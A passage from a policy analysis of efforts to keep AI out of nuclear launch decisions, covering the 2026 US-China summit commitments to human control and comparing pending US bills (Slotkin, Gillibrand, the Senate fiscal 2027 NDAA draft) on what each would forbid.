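In his September editorial, Kimball asked Trump and Xi to use their coming summit in Washington to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The summit took place later that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always remain "under human control",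 and the White House announced a follow-up exchange on AI for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful if, say, an AI system caused a military accident and each side needed to know whether the other had intended it. But it is much less than Kimball asked for. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

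In *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026), an October editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball called the summit "another missed opportunity". The White House said Trump had argued for arms control talks with both Russia and China, but the Chinese readout did not mention this. Beijing has rejected three-way talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019 and would rather negotiate an agreement among nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first. Kimball suggested the five NPT nuclear powers begin negotiating a binding declaration on human control, along with "operational best practices" for AI.

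Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, and this time Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for part of the day. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement did not set out any steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a news report by Liang. But Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control with them, which Liang saw as a possible opening.

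Kimball was less hopeful in his December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), calling the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the five NPT nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

The more relevant news for AI came the day after the Shenzhen meeting, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional operations, where the Association thinks a nuclear war could begin by mistake. It is also weaker,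 because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and a limited strike on a shared command post might not count as "major". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Does a promise without verification help?

Biden and Xi arguably gave up nothing in Lima. Leaders do not want to hand their most important decision to a machine, and even Shanahan, who worries a great deal about military AI, considers a ban on AI launch authority fairly easy to achieve. The statement has two fair defences, though they support it mainly as a beginning. First, American analysts proposed an automated nuclear response in 2019, and a public promise to China makes that idea harder to revive. Second, the two sides may have been able to agree because the statement required so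 little of them. After meeting the United States to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, China declined to continue the talks because of US arms transfers to Taiwan, but it still accepted the Lima statement.

An earlier declaration helps in judging how much the Lima statement is worth as a beginning. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They met again at Reykjavik the next year, and the negotiations that followed produced treaties with deep cuts in nuclear forces. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine soon afterwards, and Washington broke off its dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability. Since the wording was the same both times, the negotiations probably mattered much more than the declaration. By that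 standard the Lima statement has achieved little, because two years later the United States and China have still not begun sustained talks on how to carry it out.

Verification is a harder problem. Kimball expects that countries could check a launcher freeze from a distance, because satellites can count missile silos. But satellites cannot detect whether software ranked a president's options, and an update could change the software the day after an inspection. Reports to an expert group would not solve this, since a government could lie in them, but they could still help a rival that overestimated how much the other side had automated. Klare's "flash war" depends partly on countries automating in secret, and even an imperfect exchange about who reviews a warning, and how, would reduce some of that secrecy.

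China might also break its word. It seems unlikely to break the Lima promise itself, because a Chinese leader who did so would give up his own control over nuclear weapons. China's 2025 white paper gives preventing "unauthorized actions" as a reason for human control, which suggests that Beijing thinks keeping such control is in its own interest. Distrust of Beijing is a stronger objection to the broader promises the Association wants on warning and advice, where cheating could bring a military advantage and would be hard to detect. China could raise the same objection about the United States.

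Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together. A smaller step would be for China to accept the words "informing and executing". Washington already applies this wording to itself, so it could offer it without changing its policy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

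## Bills in Congress to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons

Since 2023 members of Congress have proposed several laws to keep AI out of nuclear launches, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a ban in its latest defence bill. A president can drop a policy of human control alone, but repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. People disagree about whether such a law would add anything, since human control is already US policy and almost nobody wants to give it up.

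### A spending ban and a statement of policy

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed to enforce human control by restricting federal spending. The Senate bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, would have barred the government from spending federal money to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon".

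The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under that definition, the system can select and engage targets without further help from an operator once it is activated. They defined meaningful human control as human control over which targets are selected and engaged and over "the time, location, and manner of use". The word "time" closes a gap in the Lima statement. A leader who switched on an automatic launch system before a war would not have met this standard, because the system would have chosen when to fire.

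The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) would have barred only spending to "use" such a system, so the Pentagon could arguably still have paid to develop one. Congress did not pass the bill, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

Congress did pass a weaker measure the next year, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 1638 made it US policy that the use of AI must leave intact a principle that Kimball quotes as "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a system that fired unless somebody stopped it would violate the principle, even with a human on the loop.

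But this is a statement of policy and does not bar the Pentagon from building or buying anything. The word "execution" also limits the principle to what happens after the president has decided. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further by also promising human involvement in "informing" the decision.

### The bills of 2026

Interest in legislation grew after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a news report for the Association's journal, that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Over the next two months, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the same report. In June, Trump told the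 Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which made the department's own rules look less dependable too.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the US Senate in March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban. Slotkin wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but her office says in a summary titled *AI Guardrails Act* that some military decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide".

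The summary of Slotkin's bill shows that she mainly meant to protect the president's decision, but the bill's wording is less clear. Taken literally, "execution" means carrying out a launch, so the ban might not cover an AI that ordered human crews to fire the missiles. It might cover software that helps deliver a president's order while communications are under attack, one of the possible uses that Shanahan and Hays discuss. The bill also adopts a broad legal definition of AI, which includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations. A small change to the text could make Slotkin's purpose clear.

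Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. It would restrict the use of AI in nuclear launches, and Liang reports that it would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. The bill classes nuclear command and control as a "high-consequence" use, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Senior Pentagon officials would have to approve each high-consequence use first and notify Congress. The defence secretary could field a fully autonomous weapon only if both chambers passed a resolution of approval. The bill exempts some systems, including those with defensive purposes.

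Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defence spending and on the Armed Services Committee, followed on 8 June with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. One of its stated purposes is a Pentagon policy on "maximizing autonomy" and AI systems. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), human oversight and a manual override are required only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". On 10 June, the Republican-led Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that largely followed the Coons–Reed text.

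The committee's draft bans the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang calls this prohibition categorical, so it appears to apply even if the technology becomes reliable. But the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

Most of the AI rules in the draft concern conventional weapons. People would have to be able to supervise and stop these weapons, and the Pentagon would have to record how the weapons selected targets and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The Senate Armed Services Committee says these rules would put the Pentagon's existing review process into law. The same bill directs the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", though Shanahan expects limits on agents to be hard to enforce.

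The House Armed Services Committee approved a much less detailed text on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and take account of many of the issues in the Senate draft, but would leave it more of the details to decide. Liang does not report that the House text bans AI from launching nuclear weapons.

### Where the defence bill stands

The full House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. A motion to bring that bill to the floor failed by 50 votes to 46, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. AI had little to do with either vote. POGO (2026) expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House from the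 committee's draft alone, which would keep the launch ban in the talks without a full Senate vote.

In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made a late appeal for "robust guardrails" in the final law (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step that would let the Senate combine the NDAA with a bill to keep the government open after 11 December. He said the NDAA had "come together" and that negotiators might release the text of a deal that weekend, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026).

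Until they do, the public cannot know whether the deal includes the launch ban. The deal could also fail, because Trump and House Republicans may refuse limits on military operations against Iran. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who wrote most of these proposals, will then control the House.

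### What each text would forbid

Three hypothetical systems show how the texts differ. The first launches nuclear missiles by itself when its sensors indicate an attack. The second ranks possible nuclear strikes for the president to choose from. The third estimates whether an early-warning alert reflects a real attack. The table below is an interpretation of the wording, and a court or the Pentagon's lawyers might interpret it differently. The entries for Gillibrand's bill are based on the accounts by Liang and Responsible Statecraft.

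| Text | Launches by itself | Offers a menu of strikes | Assesses a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu–Beyer–Buck bill, 2023 | Forbids spending to use it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Against US policy, but no ban | Allowed | Allowed |
| Slotkin bill, March 2026 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gillibrand bill, June 2026 | Forbidden, or at least subject to a vote of Congress | Forbidden if the software selects targets | Probably allowed with senior approval and notice to Congress |
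| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2023 bill mentions selecting targets, but its ban covers only autonomous weapons systems, which can attack without further human help. The ban would not cover software that only gives a president a menu of targets. It would apply if the Pentagon connected the software to the missiles so that the software could both choose the targets and fire.

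Gillibrand's bill is the only one that might block the menu, depending on what counts as targeting. Software that picks which command posts to destroy would clearly count, but software that sorts plans written by officers might not, and would then fall under the approval rule for nuclear command and control. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the warning system, because the Pentagon could argue that detecting an attack is a defensive purpose and therefore exempt.

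Every other bill bans only AI that could launch nuclear weapons on its own, which almost nobody wants. The bills would still allow AI to draw up the president's menu of strike options and to warn of incoming attacks, uses that worry the Association more.

### What the Association has asked Congress to do

In his July remarks to the Nobel laureates, Kimball called for "new national legislation" because he considers "changeable" policies and executive orders inadequate. He wanted "enforceable and clear prohibitions" that ensure meaningful human control, accountability and democratic oversight. Klare and Liang had asked Congress for oversight in their November 2024 issue brief.

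None of this is an endorsement of a particular bill. Klare and Liang gave their professional opinions of Gillibrand's bill. Klare told Responsible Statecraft that it was "ambitious" because it set out a broad framework for military AI, and Liang thought it appropriate to make the Pentagon "explain and justify" new AI tools in nuclear matters. Liang's article on the Senate draft notes that the targeting ban is missing but, as a news report, does not ask Congress to add one.

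The Senate committee's ban would put into law Kimball's request that humans keep the decision to launch. None of the texts would clearly require the physical separation he wants between AI-assisted warning and launch authority. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to meeting his request to keep AI from selecting nuclear targets. It also comes closest to the oversight that the 2024 brief sought, because the Pentagon itself would tell Congress about new nuclear uses of AI.

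The Senate committee's rules for conventional weapons could help with the Association's scenario in which planning software recommends a strike on a shared command post. If the rules cover such software, realistic testing before a war might reveal that the software gives too little weight to escalation. However, Liang does not describe any requirement to check for shared sites. The Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the testing.

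### Objections to a statute

A launch ban would largely repeat existing policy. In May 2026, the Trump administration restated the promise to keep a human in the loop, and section 1638 already writes human action in carrying out a launch into US law. Congress might therefore focus its limited attention on the least likely danger and believe it had dealt with AI.

This is a good argument for doing more than passing a launch ban, but a weaker argument against the ban itself. Section 1638 does not forbid anything outright, and the executive branch can reword its own promise without Congress, as it did in May. A ban would also give officers, who must obey legal orders, firmer grounds to reject an instruction to connect AI to launch authority. A company that has accepted "any lawful use" of its models could still cite the ban to refuse such a use.

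Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked Responsible Statecraft what penalties would apply to people who broke the new rules. Neither the 2023 bill nor Slotkin's contains any. Klare considered the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills "very strict", but he conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". Much of nuclear command is secret, so outsiders would find it hard to discover a violation.

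Vagueness is a more serious problem for some texts than for others. Kimball used the phrase "meaningful human control" in July without defining it. The 2023 bill defined it, but in terms better suited to weapons than to a president's decisions. Under that definition, a president who approved a target and a time after two minutes of AI advice would have controlled both, however little he understood. González makes a similar objection to the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Slotkin's limits on autonomous weapons, because the bill does not explain "appropriate". Neither Slotkin's nuclear ban nor the Senate committee's uses either phrase, so this objection does not apply to them. The committee's ban instead depends on what counts as a "decision", which is clear when a machine fires by itself and much less clear when a president approves whatever it recommends.

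Some people also fear that limits will slow useful tools. In an order on AI in June, Trump refused to "stifle" innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House as more favourable to innovation and the Senate as sometimes more rigid, although she is writing about defence technology in general. A launch ban would restrict the Pentagon very little, since it says it does not want such a system. The committee's Republicans accepted the ban in a bill that otherwise promotes military AI.

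Gillibrand's proposals have greater drawbacks. A complete ban on AI in nuclear targeting would rule out some peacetime planning, where Lin thinks people have time to check the software's work. Congress could reduce this problem by forbidding AI target selection during a crisis and requiring approval for it at other times. The approval rule could also delay warning software that might give a president an extra minute or two, but the Pentagon buys such systems over years, so a review before deployment need not delay decisions in an emergency.

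González calls it "misleading" to say that the proposed legislation would prohibit military use of AI at all. He points out that Gillibrand's bill would let an official such as Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary who strongly favours military AI, approve its use in nuclear command and control. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote on the most dangerous systems than rely on waivers and reports. A vote on every change to nuclear software would be impractical, and Congress could not debate many of the changes in public. Notifying the committees that oversee the Pentagon is a reasonable compromise, but only if their members are willing to object.

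Congress could also put the word "informing" from the 2022 policy into law. The government has already promised human involvement at that stage, so the new law would mainly require it to show Congress how people check the warnings and options that reach the president.
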